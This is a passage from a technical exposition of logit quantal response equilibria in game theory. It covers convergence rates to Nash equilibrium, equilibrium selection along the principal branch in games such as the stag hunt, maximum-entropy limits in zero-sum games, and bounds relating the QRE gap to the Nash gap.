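This approximation gives 0.511 at τ = 0.01, which is correct to three decimals, and 0.610 at τ = 0.1, where the true value is 0.607. At τ = 1 it gives 1.6, which is not a probability, so it is useful only at low temperatures.

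Column's error is smaller. Near p = 1/2, the log odds are about 4(p − 1/2), or 4.39τ. Substituting this into the second equation gives

q ≈ 0.1 + 0.44τ².

Column's error has no term proportional to τ because Row's Nash mixture is even, and an even mixture requires no payoff difference. Column's Nash mixture is uneven, so Row must create a payoff difference for Column by playing T slightly more than half the time. If Row's prize is X, Column's Nash odds are X to 1, and the slope of Row's error in τ is (log X)/2. Raising the prize from 9 to 99 roughly doubles the slope, to 2.30. The prize's effect on Row's play therefore disappears as τ falls to zero, but at any low positive temperature a larger prize leaves Row further from 1/2.

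The linear rate holds at every regular equilibrium. Roughly, a mixed equilibrium is regular if it uses every action that ties for best, and if a small change in payoffs moves it by a proportionally small amount. Osawa's distorted payoffs explain the rate. At temperature τ, the bonuses change the payoffs of the actions in use by amounts proportional to τ, so the equilibrium also moves in proportion to τ. Actions outside the mix are strictly worse, and their probabilities are exponentially small, so they don't affect the slope.

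The effort game from the earlier section has strict equilibria at p = 0 and p = 1 and a mixed equilibrium at p = 0.4. At τ = 0.1, its three logit equilibria are at 0.022, 0.329 and 0.997. At τ = 0.05, they are at 0.0003, 0.374 and 0.999994. By τ = 0.01, the outer two are within 10⁻¹⁷ of their limits, while the middle one, at 0.396, is still 0.004 away.

The difference matters to anyone who uses a low temperature to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Getting every probability within 0.01 of its Nash value requires a temperature of about 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma but about 0.009 in the running example, although the two games have similar payoff ranges.

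### Degenerate games

The approach can be slower still when an equilibrium is not regular. In the minority game, suppose Ann and Carol take the first option and Bob takes the second. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, but Ann and Carol are each indifferent, since switching would only put them in a pair with Bob. Ann's sole reason to stay is that Carol might move, which would leave Ann alone on the first option. Let s be the probability that either of them errs. Bob's errors are negligible, so the logit condition is

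log((1 − s)/s) = s/τ.

If s were proportional to τ, the right-hand side would stay constant as τ fell to zero, while the left-hand side grew without limit. So s must shrink more slowly than τ, roughly as τ log(1/τ). When the temperature τ falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the error s falls from 0.034 to 0.0052, a factor of about six and a half.

The rate can be much worse in a game with more players. Suppose four people each choose In or Out, and Out always pays 0. In pays 1, −4, 16 or −64 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others also choose In. If each of the others chooses In with probability x, the expected payoff of In is

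(1 − x)³ − 12x(1 − x)² + 48x²(1 − x) − 64x³ = (1 − 5x)³.

In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses In with probability 1/5. The payoff is very flat around that point, so the symmetric logit equilibrium approaches it slowly as the temperature τ falls. The logit probability of In, x, satisfies (5x − 1)³ = τ log((1 − x)/x). The logarithm tends to log 4 as τ falls to zero, so the distance from 1/5 shrinks only as the cube root of τ. At τ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, x is 0.290, 0.245 and 0.222, so each tenfold cut in τ only about halves the error.

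But a player gains very little by deviating. At τ = 0.01 the probability of In is nearly a quarter above its Nash value. In earns only 0.011 less than Out, though, and a player would gain 0.003 by always playing Out.

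## Which Nash equilibrium does the limit select?

Every strict equilibrium is the limit of some logit equilibria, so a game with two strict equilibria has at least two limits, and the limit theorem does not determine which one to select. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper proposed following a continuous path of logit equilibria from uniform play, the only logit equilibrium at infinite temperature, towards zero temperature. The Nash equilibrium at the end of this path is called the limiting logit equilibrium.

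### The path from uniform play

The logit correspondence is the set of all logit equilibria at all temperatures. It is easier to picture in terms of the precision λ, which rises from zero as the temperature falls. If a game has K probabilities to find, the logit conditions give K equations, and λ adds one more unknown, so the solutions usually form curves. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games these curves never cross, fork, or stop at a finite λ. ("Almost all" means that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of giving an exception.)

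For small λ there is only one logit equilibrium, so exactly one curve, called the principal branch, leaves λ = 0. The curve cannot stop, and it cannot return to λ = 0, where its starting point is the only equilibrium, so it must continue to infinite λ, where it reaches a single Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) extends the result to any sufficiently smooth response rule under which players choose better actions more often and, as the noise vanishes, stop choosing worse ones.

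Other curves may also exist, and Bland and Turocy note that each joins two Nash equilibria and turns back at some finite precision. The number of logit equilibria at a given temperature is therefore odd in all but exceptional games, because the principal branch passes through that temperature an odd number of times and every other curve an even number of times. The principal branch can also turn back, so following it may require raising the temperature for a while before lowering it again. Players whose noise only fell would have to jump to a different logit equilibrium at such a turn.

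The matching game from an earlier section, in which two players earn 1 each for choosing the same action, is one of the exceptions, because its path splits into three at τ = 1/2, one for each Nash equilibrium. If a match on the first action pays 1.01 instead of 1, the split disappears and the path leads to both players choosing the first action. Symmetry often causes such splits. Zhang finds them in a quarter of all symmetric games with two players and two actions, those in which the players do best by choosing differently. In these games he follows only the profiles in which both players use the same strategy, and the path then ends at the mixed equilibrium.

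One argument for the principal branch is that people start out with little idea of what their actions are worth and learn as they play. If their precision λ rises from zero, the branch describes how their play changes. Experimenters' estimates of λ do usually rise with experience, but the argument also requires the players to stay in equilibrium at every step.

### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing.

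| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Let s be the probability that a player hunts stag. In a logit equilibrium both players have the same s, because each player's response rises with the other's probability of stag, and

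log(s/(1 − s)) = (4s − 3)/τ.

| τ | s on the principal branch | s at other logit equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.472 | none |
| 2 | 0.281 | none |
| 1 | 0.059 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.867 and 0.972 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.782 and 0.99995 |

The path ends at hare, although both players would earn more from stag. The stag equilibrium lies on a separate curve that never meets the principal branch. That curve appears only below about τ = 0.28, where a pair of equilibria emerges at s = 0.925. As τ falls further, one of them moves to stag and the other to the mixed equilibrium.

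We can predict where the path ends without computing it. At s = 1/2, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2, so at any finite temperature the softmax response puts more probability on hare, and s = 1/2 is not a logit equilibrium. The path starts just below 1/2 and can never cross it, so it must end at hare, the only Nash equilibrium with s below 1/2. By the same argument, the path would end at stag if hare paid less than 2.

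In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called equilibria like hare risk-dominant. In a two-player game with two actions per player and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Each player loses 1 by deviating from stag and 3 by deviating from hare, so the products are 1 for stag and 9 for hare. In symmetric games of this kind, the risk-dominant action is the better response to an opponent who plays each action with probability 1/2, so the path always ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

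Zhang proves a version for symmetric two-player coordination games with more actions. The path ends at an action if that action is the unique best response whenever it is the opponent's most likely one, ties included. Being the best response whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time is not enough, as his example with these payoffs for the player choosing the row shows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
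|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **2** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Action 1 meets the weaker condition, and action 3 is the best response to uniform play, but the path ends at action 2. Action 3 gains probability at first. Action 1 does badly against action 3, so its probability falls toward zero. Action 2 then does better than action 3 as long as the opponent plays action 2 more than a third of the time.

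Players with poor information may find it even harder to stay at stag. Osawa studies large populations in which each person sees the actions of k randomly chosen others and makes a logit response to that sample. With k = 2 or 3, the stag hunt has only one equilibrium at every positive temperature, and it approaches hare as the temperature falls. A hunter who sees three others prefers stag only if all three hunt it, because if only two do, stag is worth 2.67 and hare is worth 3. If a small fraction of the population hunts hare, nearly three times that fraction will see at least one of them and choose hare too, so hare spreads through the population.

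### Adding an action that nobody should play

Whether the limit selects stag or hare can depend on a strictly dominated action. For example, each hunter could also have the option to whistle, which always earns exactly 1 less than hunting stag. If hunting stag earns 20 against a whistler, then whistling earns 19 against another whistler, 3 against a stag hunter and −1 against a hare hunter. Hunting hare still earns 3 in every case.

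Whistling is strictly dominated, so no Nash equilibrium uses it, and the three original equilibria are unchanged. But against an opponent who plays uniformly, stag now earns 8 on average and hare earns 3. At τ = 1, the logit equilibrium puts probability 0.728 on stag, 0.268 on whistling and 0.004 on hare. As the temperature falls, the probability of whistling goes to zero, but by then each hunter has good reason to expect the other to hunt stag, so the path converges to the equilibrium where both hunt stag.

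Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, proves that in any symmetric two-player game, adding one strictly dominated action can make the path end at any strict equilibrium we choose. Hilbe's duplicated safe option, described earlier, had a similar effect in one game. This sensitivity is not purely a defect, because Zhang's thesis cites a 1990 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which dominated actions did affect which equilibrium people reached. But anyone who uses the path to predict an outcome has to decide which dominated actions the players consider.

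### When one player has more at stake

*A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) claims that the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games generally, for any quantal response rule with a certain monotonicity property. Zhang's thesis identifies a mistake in the proof, which in effect assumes that each player's action in the risk-dominant equilibrium is the better response to an opponent who plays both actions with equal probability. The conclusion is right when this assumption holds, but the assumption can fail in an asymmetric game, where the players' stakes may differ. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that the path can then end at the other equilibrium.

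Here is a game in which it does. Row and Column earn something only if they choose the same one of two technologies.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

The product of the losses from deviating is 9 at A and 12 at B, so B is risk-dominant. Against a coin toss, Row prefers A by 2.5 and Column prefers B by 1. On the principal branch, the probabilities that Row and Column choose A are 0.629 and 0.470 at τ = 4, 0.808 and 0.529 at τ = 2, and 0.996 and 0.728 at τ = 1. The branch ends at A, even though B is risk-dominant. Row has more at stake, so Row's play is less noisy at a given temperature, and Row chooses A with high probability while τ is still fairly large. Once that probability exceeds three quarters, A is also Column's better reply.

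Multiplying Column's payoffs by 4, so that Column earns 4 at A and 12 at B, does not change the Nash equilibria. B also remains risk-dominant, because both products grow by the same factor. But the path now ends at B. The switch happens at a multiplier of about 1.9.

This property is awkward because multiplying Column's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change Column's preferences. The rescaling matters only because using the same temperature for both players treats one unit of Row's payoff as equal to one unit of Column's. That assumption is easier to defend when both players earn money on the same scale. Zhang shows that if the players' total losses from miscoordination are equal (here, if 9 + 4 equalled 1 + 3), the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. As one player's stakes become negligible, the path instead leads to the equilibrium containing the action the other player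 would prefer against an opponent who plays each action with probability 1/2.

### The square-root rule

The point at which the path switches has a simple formula under the logarithmic penalty, −τ Σ log x(a), but not under the logit response. Zhang and Hofbauer prove that in two-action coordination games the logarithmic penalty leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of the players' deviation losses. In the technology game, the sum is √9 + √1 = 4 for A and √4 + √3 ≈ 3.73 for B, so the path ends at A. Multiplying Column's payoffs by K changes the sums to 3 + √K and 2 + √(3K), so the path ends at B when K is above about 1.87.

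For the logit response the switch comes at K = 1.905, so the two responses select different equilibria in a narrow range of K. At K = 1.89, for example, the logit path ends at A and the logarithmic path at B. Zhang compared six types of noise and found that they agree closely, so the payoffs matter much more than the shape of the noise in games of this size. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, identify a range of these games in which every regular rule leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, provided that both players share the rule, it depends only on payoff differences, and it ignores the actions' labels. The technology game lies outside this range.

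Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, extend the square-root rule to any number of actions, for two players who earn something only when they match. Their proof also covers more players. For each action, let a_i be player i's payoff when everybody chooses it, and let U be λ times the probability that everybody does. The equilibrium conditions require the ratio

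U / Π_i (1 + a_i U)

to be the same for every action. As U grows, this ratio rises to a single peak and then falls. Near uniform play, every U is small and the common ratio is low. As the ratio rises along the path, the action with the lowest peak reaches its peak first. The ratio cannot go any higher, so it falls, with that action's U growing on the far side of its peak while all the others shrink back towards zero. The path therefore ends at the action with the lowest peak.

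With two players, the height of the peak is 1/(√a_1 + √a_2)², which gives the square-root rule. With three players, the rule can fail. Dong and Zhang compare an action that pays the players 16, 1 and 1 with another that pays each of them 4.41. The sums of the square roots are 6 and 6.3, so the rule favours the second action, but the first has a slightly lower peak (0.0334 against 0.0336) and the path ends at that action. Dong and Zhang offer no comparable rule for the logit response.

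### An equilibrium that no logit path reaches

Roger Myerson used this game in 1978 to show why one might want a refinement that discards implausible Nash equilibria:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both (T,L) and (B,R) are Nash equilibria. At (B,R), a player who switches alone neither gains nor loses, but switching is better if there is any chance that the other player will switch too. In any logit equilibrium Column plays L with positive probability, so T earns more than B and Row plays T more than half the time. No logit equilibrium at any temperature is therefore close to (B,R). Each player chooses the better action (T for Row, L for Column) with probability 0.659 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1.

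*Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2018) discusses a harder case, adapted from Myerson, in which each player has a third, very bad action. Both players receive the payoff in the table, where c > 0.

| | L | R | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 | −7 − c |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Z** | −7 − c | −7 | −7 |

At (B,R), Row gains by switching to T if Column is more than c times as likely to play L by mistake as to play Z. It is hard to imagine players staying at (B,R) if c is 0.01, but caution seems reasonable if c is 100,000 dollars. Velez and Brown find that regular QRE can approach (B,R), which makes it what they call an empirical equilibrium, if and only if c is greater than 1.

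The logit limit is not (B,R) for any value of c. Near (B,R), Column earns about 0 from L and about −7 from Z, so L is about exp(7/τ) times as likely as Z. For any fixed c, this ratio exceeds c at a low enough temperature. T then becomes better than B, and Row moves away from B. For c = 100,000, this happens once τ is below about 0.61. A large possible loss can therefore keep logit players away from T at moderate temperatures, but it does not affect the limit.

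### Weakly dominated actions can survive

An action is weakly dominated if another action never does worse and sometimes does better. B is weakly dominated in this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column always prefers L by 1, so in a logit equilibrium Column plays R with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)). T's advantage over B equals this probability, and Row's log odds on T are

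1 / (τ (1 + exp(1/τ))).

As τ falls, the exponential grows much faster than 1/τ, so the log odds tend to zero. Row plays T with probability 0.567 at τ = 1, 0.508 at τ = 0.2 and 0.5001 at τ = 0.1. In the limit, Row plays the dominated action half the time.

Most refinements exclude this outcome. Selten's trembling-hand perfection, introduced in 1975, requires an equilibrium to be the limit of profiles in which every player plays every action with positive probability, but plays anything other than a best response with a probability that shrinks to zero. If Column trembles at all, T is Row's only best response, so only (T,L) is perfect. A logit Row instead weighs the expected loss from playing B against τ, and here that loss shrinks to zero faster than τ does. Row's equal split also depends on how the actions are listed. If B is listed twice, the limit puts a total probability of 2/3 on the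 two copies.

The same mechanism can sustain cooperation. In a game from Zhang's thesis, Row can pay 1 to give Column a benefit of 2, and Column can pay 1 to punish Row for keeping the money.

| | Punish | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Keep** | −5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Punishing is weakly dominated, and the only strict equilibrium is (Keep, Ignore). But the logit path ends with Row always giving and Column punishing half the time. As Row gives more often, Column's expected loss from punishing disappears, so Column has no strong reason to stop. With a fine of 4 instead of 5, the path starts in the same direction, and Row gives 69% of the time at τ = 0.5. But at τ = 1/3 Row gives less than 10% of the time, and the path ends at (Keep, Ignore). Zhang compares this with a 2008 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann, in which contributions to a group project were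 high only when each unit spent on punishment cost the victim three or four. The experimental groups were larger than two, so the comparison is only qualitative.

Velez and Brown defend limits like these on empirical grounds. Almost every refinement since Selten's has ruled out weakly dominated play, yet experimenters keep observing it, even in games designed to give every player a dominant strategy. Velez and Brown argue that a researcher should reject an equilibrium only if no plausible behaviour comes close to it. They count behaviour as plausible when people play one action more often than another only if it earns them more. Every limit of logit equilibria passes this test, including the one in which Row plays B half the time.

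Their argument doesn't single out that limit, though. In the game above, every Nash equilibrium in which Row plays T at least half the time passes their test, and the logit limit is at the edge of that range. The evidence that people play dominated actions is a good reason not to discard such equilibria automatically, but it doesn't support a probability of exactly 1/2.

### Zero-sum games: the greatest entropy

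In two-player zero-sum games, the path of logit equilibria ends at the Nash equilibrium with the greatest total entropy. There is only one logit equilibrium at each positive temperature, so the path never branches or turns back.

Let (x, y) be the logit equilibrium at temperature τ and (x′, y′) any Nash equilibrium. As before, u is Row's expected payoff and −u is Column's. Row's x maximises Row's regularised payoff against y, so it does at least as well as x′:

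u(x, y) + τH(x) ≥ u(x′, y) + τH(x′).

Column's y does at least as well against x as y′ does:

−u(x, y) + τH(y) ≥ −u(x, y′) + τH(y′).

Adding the two lines cancels u(x, y) and leaves

τ[H(x) + H(y)] ≥ τ[H(x′) + H(y′)] + u(x′, y) − u(x, y′).

Let v be Row's payoff at (x′, y′). Column cannot gain by leaving y′, so u(x′, y) is at least v. Row cannot gain by leaving x′, so u(x, y′) is at most v. The last two terms therefore add up to zero or more, and

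H(x) + H(y) ≥ H(x′) + H(y′).

In a zero-sum game, the logit equilibrium at every temperature τ has at least as much entropy as any Nash equilibrium. Entropy is continuous, so the same is true of any limit of logit equilibria as τ falls to zero. By the limit theorem, any such limit is a Nash equilibrium, so it has the maximum entropy among Nash equilibria. Only one Nash equilibrium can have this maximum. The Nash equilibria form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave, so the average of two different maximisers would be a Nash equilibrium with more entropy than either. The whole path therefore converges to this equilibrium.

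In Matching Pennies with Pass, this selects the limit we found earlier, in which Column plays each of its three options a third of the time. The proof requires the players to have opposed interests. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium has the greatest entropy, but the path ends at hare, where entropy is zero.

In a second example, the maximum is not uniform. It uses the game from the first section in which player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if both choose A, wins 1 if both choose B, and wins nothing otherwise. Each player chooses A a third of the time in equilibrium. Suppose two people play this game in both roles at once, so that each chooses a plan such as "A as player 1, B as player 2". In a Nash equilibrium, each person must choose A a third of the time in each role, but the game does not determine how often a person chooses A in both roles. If that probability is t, the four plans AA,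 AB, BA and BB have probabilities t, 1/3 − t, 1/3 − t and 1/3 + t, and any t from 0 to 1/3 gives a Nash equilibrium.

Entropy is greatest when the two choices are independent, so the logit limit has t = 1/9. Zhang's thesis reaches the same result by showing that the logit equilibria of a game correspond one to one with those of its two-role version, in which the choices for the two roles are always independent.

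The entropy proof works for any other strictly convex penalty that is finite at some Nash equilibrium. The limit is then the Nash equilibrium with the smallest total penalty. With the quadratic penalty we minimise the sum of squared probabilities and get t = 1/12. With the logarithmic penalty we maximise the sum of log probabilities and get t ≈ 0.130. A player who uses a strategy from either of these equilibria, or from the one entropy selects, has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent playing a Nash strategy.

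## What does the QRE gap certify about closeness to Nash equilibrium?

Using a logit equilibrium at low temperature to approximate a Nash equilibrium introduces two errors. The computed profile is only roughly a logit equilibrium, and a logit equilibrium is only roughly a Nash equilibrium. The limit results above concern the second error and hold only as τ falls to zero. The QRE gap measures the first error at any chosen temperature. Combining the QRE gap with a bound on the second error gives a bound on the Nash gap.

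### A closed form for the gap

The QRE gap is the Nash gap of the regularised game, the most that any single player could gain there by deviating alone:

QRE gap of x = max_i [ max_z (u_i(z, x_−i) + τH(z)) − u_i(x) − τH(x_i) ],

where z ranges over player i's mixed strategies. Call the expression in square brackets player i's regularised gain, R_i. The same player's gain in the original game is the Nash gain, N_i = max_a v_i(a) − u_i(x). The Nash gap is the largest N_i and the QRE gap is the largest R_i.

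The softmax response s_i attains the maximum over z, which we found earlier to be c_i = τ log Σ_a exp(v_i(a)/τ). Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

τ log s_i(a) = v_i(a) − c_i.

The KL divergence from x_i to s_i is KL(x_i, s_i) = Σ_a x_i(a) log(x_i(a)/s_i(a)). Multiplying by τ and substituting the line above,

τ KL(x_i, s_i) = τ Σ_a x_i(a) log x_i(a) − Σ_a x_i(a) (v_i(a) − c_i) = c_i − u_i(x) − τH(x_i) = R_i.

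A player's regularised gain is therefore exactly τ times the KL divergence from the player's strategy to the softmax response. Cen and colleagues use this identity for potential games, and *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for general games. The order of the two distributions matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. With x_i first, the gain is finite even when x_i gives some action zero probability, because the softmax gives every action positive probability.

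### From one gap to the other

The best action has the largest softmax probability, exp((max_a v_i(a) − c_i)/τ), so

c_i = max_a v_i(a) − τ log max_a s_i(a).

Putting this into the formula for R_i and rearranging gives an exact relation between the two gains:

N_i = R_i + τ [ H(x_i) + log max_a s_i(a) ].

The logarithm of a probability is never positive. Dropping it gives the certificate

N_i ≤ R_i + τH(x_i) ≤ R_i + τ log m_i,

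where m_i is the number of player i's actions. The first inequality also has a direct explanation. A player who switches to a pure best response collects N_i in payoff and forfeits an entropy bonus of τH(x_i), and the net result cannot exceed R_i, the best possible gain in the regularised game.

For the converse, the largest of m_i probabilities is at least 1/m_i, so its logarithm is at least −log m_i, and entropy is never negative. Hence

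N_i ≥ R_i − τ log m_i.

The two gains differ by at most τ log m_i, so the two gaps differ by at most τ log m, where m is the largest number of actions any player has.

Both extremes occur in the running example. If both players toss fair coins, Row's Nash gain is 2, as in the first section. At τ = 0.1 its regularised gain is 1.931, which is lower by τ log 2 ≈ 0.069. If instead Row always plays T while Column plays L with probability 0.1, Row's two actions have equal expected payoffs, so its Nash gain is zero. Its regularised gain is then 0.069, because mixing evenly would add τ log 2 in entropy bonus without lowering Row's expected payoff.

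An analyst can use the converse bound to reject a profile as an approximate Nash equilibrium. If a profile has a QRE gap of 1.931 at τ = 0.1, its Nash gap is at least 1.861, so it is far from equilibrium in payoff terms.

Keeping each player's own entropy in the bound, as an intermediate step in a proof by Gemp and colleagues does, makes the bound much tighter when strategies are nearly pure. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier section at τ = 0.5, each player cooperates with probability 0.0003. The general term τ log 2 is 0.35, while the entropy term τH(x_i) is 0.0015, close to the true Nash gap of 0.0013.

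Some published bounds are much looser. Gemp and colleagues also bound the Nash gap using τ times the logarithm of the product of all players' action counts, which equals the sum of τ log m_i over all players. With ten players and ten actions each, this term is about 23τ, compared with about 2.3τ in the player-by-player bound. The larger term is appropriate for bounding NashConv, the sum of all players' gains, but is unnecessary for bounding the largest single gain.

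### The Nash gap of an exact logit equilibrium

At a QRE every R_i is zero and x_i equals s_i, so the relation above becomes

N_i = τ [ H(x_i) + log max_a x_i(a) ].

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, derive this formula and note that it is exact. It depends only on the temperature and the player's own probabilities. If a player mixes uniformly in a QRE, the entropy is log m_i, the log of the largest probability is −log m_i, and the gain is zero. If the player's strategy is nearly pure, both terms are close to zero, and so is the gain. The gain is largest between these extremes.

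To find the maximum, fix the largest probability at b. Entropy is then greatest when the other m − 1 actions share the remaining 1 − b equally, and the bracket becomes

log b − b log b − (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(m − 1)).

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

log( b(m − 1)/(1 − b) ) = 1/b.

Now write w = (1 − b)/b, so that 1/b = 1 + w. The condition becomes (m − 1)/w = e^(1+w), or

w e^w = (m − 1)/e.

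The solution is w = W((m − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w e^w. Substituting the condition back into the bracket cancels the logarithms and leaves w itself. So in any QRE, a player with m actions can gain at most

τ W((m − 1)/e).

Hussain and colleagues state the maximum as a longer expression, which simplifies to this one.

| Actions | General term τ log m | Largest gain at an exact QRE |
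|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69τ | 0.28τ |
| 3 | 1.10τ | 0.46τ |
| 10 | 2.30τ | 1.10τ |
| 100 | 4.61τ | 2.63τ |
| 1000 | 6.91τ | 4.42τ |

With two actions, a player can gain the most by deviating when the better action is worth 1.28τ more than the other. The player then chooses the better action with probability 0.782 and loses 1.28τ on the other 21.8% of plays, or 0.278τ on average. In the running example at τ = 1, Column plays R with probability 0.687 and could gain about 0.25 by always playing R, close to the maximum of 0.278.

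At low temperatures, the formula gives the same rates as the section on the zero-temperature limit. Column's mixing probability tends to 0.1 as τ falls, so its Nash gain is approximately τ(H(0.1) + log 0.9) ≈ 0.22τ. Row's mixing probability tends to 0.5, and its gain vanishes faster than τ. Near a strict equilibrium, the bracketed term is exponentially small.

All these relations hold for each player separately, so they still hold when players have different temperatures, with τ_i in place of τ. Hussain and colleagues use this to choose temperatures for learning players. They repeatedly lower the temperature of only the player whose gain is currently the largest, since that player alone determines the Nash gap.

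### A worked certificate

Suppose a computation on the running example stops at p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, with temperature τ = 0.1. The logit equilibrium at this temperature is p = 0.607 and q = 0.104, so the computation has nearly converged. An analyst who doesn't know the equilibrium can still check the profile as follows.

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | T 0.9, B 0.9 | L 0.4, R 0.6 |
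| Strategy | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Softmax response | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.119, 0.881 |
| KL divergence | 0.0201 | 0.0018 |
| Regularised gain R_i | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
| R_i + τH(x_i) | 0.0693 | 0.0327 |
| R_i + τ log 2 | 0.0713 | 0.0695 |
| True Nash gain | 0 | 0.0200 |

The QRE gap is about 0.002, and the certified bound on the Nash gap is about 0.07. The true Nash gap is 0.02, the amount Column could gain by always playing R.

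Nearly all of the 0.07 comes from the temperature. Running the computation for longer could remove at most 0.002, so a much better certificate of this kind requires a lower temperature. The bound is also loose for Row. Row's actions tie, so it can't improve its payoff by deviating, but the bound allows for a loss of τH(x_i) by a player who mixes almost evenly. The exact relation includes the term log max_a s_i(a), which for Row is log 0.5 and cancels the other terms.

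### Choosing a temperature and a stopping point

To guarantee a Nash gap of at most ε, divide ε between the two errors. Cen and colleagues divide it equally:

τ = ε / (2 log m), stopping once the QRE gap is at most ε/2.

The certificate then gives ε/2 + τ log m = ε. For the running example with ε = 0.1, the temperature τ is 0.072 and the threshold ε/2 is 0.05. The number of actions m enters only through a logarithm, so going from two actions to a thousand divides τ by only about ten.

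Splitting ε equally between τ log m and the stopping threshold δ is the best choice for the method that Cen and colleagues analyse. Their bound on the number of steps grows as 1/(τδ)², and with τ log m + δ fixed at ε, τδ is largest when the two terms are equal. Both τ and δ are then proportional to ε, so the bound grows as 1/ε⁴.

Other methods favour a different division of ε between the QRE gap and the temperature. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) gives algorithms for two-player zero-sum games that need a number of steps proportional to 1/τ but only to the logarithm of the accuracy, so lowering the temperature adds more steps than tightening the accuracy. A gap threshold of ε/10 would permit τ = 0.9ε/log m, nearly twice the temperature that an even split allows, for a modest number of extra steps per unit of 1/τ.

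The recipe is conservative. In the running example, the exact logit equilibrium at τ = 0.072 has a Nash gap of 0.016, a sixth of the target. Someone who can solve for the logit equilibrium exactly can instead use the Lambert bound and set τ = 0.1/0.278 = 0.36, five times higher.

If the temperature τ is too high, the Nash gap stops shrinking no matter how long the algorithm runs. Cen and colleagues tested their method on a random potential game with four players and twenty actions each. The run at τ = 0.01 reached the QRE faster than the run at τ = 0.001, but its Nash gap stalled, and the run at τ = 0.001 ended with a much smaller one. At τ = 0.01, the general term τ log 20 is 0.030, while the Lambert bound limits the Nash gap at an exact QRE to at most 0.015.

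### Zero is not always good news

A QRE gap of zero certifies almost nothing about closeness to Nash equilibrium when the temperature is high. The logit equilibrium of the running example at τ = 100 is p = 0.510, q = 0.500, and its QRE gap is zero by definition. Row earns 4.5 from T and 0.5 from B but plays B nearly half the time, so Row could gain 1.96 by always playing T. The certificate for this profile is 69, while the largest payoff in the game is 9.

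Sun and colleagues prove that the QRE gap shrinks by a constant factor per step in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1, if τ is more than twice the players' total number of actions. For two players with two actions each, that means τ > 8. The certificate τ log 2 is then above 5.5, which is uninformative because no Nash gap in such a game can exceed 1.

In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, three players have three, four and five actions, so the theorem requires τ > 24. Suppose the player with five actions has one with payoff 1 and four with payoff 0. At τ = 24, the softmax response plays the action with payoff 1 with probability 0.207, and the player could gain 0.793 by always playing it. They acknowledge that their condition on τ prevents the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium. They treat τ as a given feature of the players, the first of the two readings of the temperature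 described earlier, so convergence to the QRE is the result they want.

Conversely, a Nash equilibrium can have a positive QRE gap. As we saw earlier, at the Nash equilibrium of the running example Column could raise its entropy by 0.368 without losing any payoff, so the QRE gap there is 0.368τ at every temperature τ. At τ = 0.1 this is 0.037, about eighteen times the QRE gap of the profile in the worked certificate. At that temperature, the profile in the worked certificate therefore has the smaller QRE gap, even though its Nash gap is larger.

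A Nash equilibrium has a QRE gap of zero at a positive temperature only if every player mixes evenly over all of their actions. A zero gap means that each strategy equals its softmax response and so uses every action. In a Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have equal payoffs, and the softmax of equal payoffs is uniform. Matching Pennies has such an equilibrium, but most games do not. The gap can still be tiny at a strict equilibrium, where R_i = −τ log s_i(a) and s_i(a) is the softmax probability of the equilibrium action a. For mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma at τ = 0.5, R_i is 0.00017.

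### Close in payoff, far in strategy

The guarantees so far concern payoffs, and a profile with a small Nash gap can still be far from equilibrium. The first section gave a profile of the running example with a Nash gap of 0.1 in which Row's probability was off by a half. The distance can be even larger in a game with one player, who chooses between an action worth 1 and another worth 1 − δ, where δ > 0. The only Nash equilibrium is to always play the first action. Always playing the second has a Nash gap of δ, but it is as far from the equilibrium as a strategy can be.

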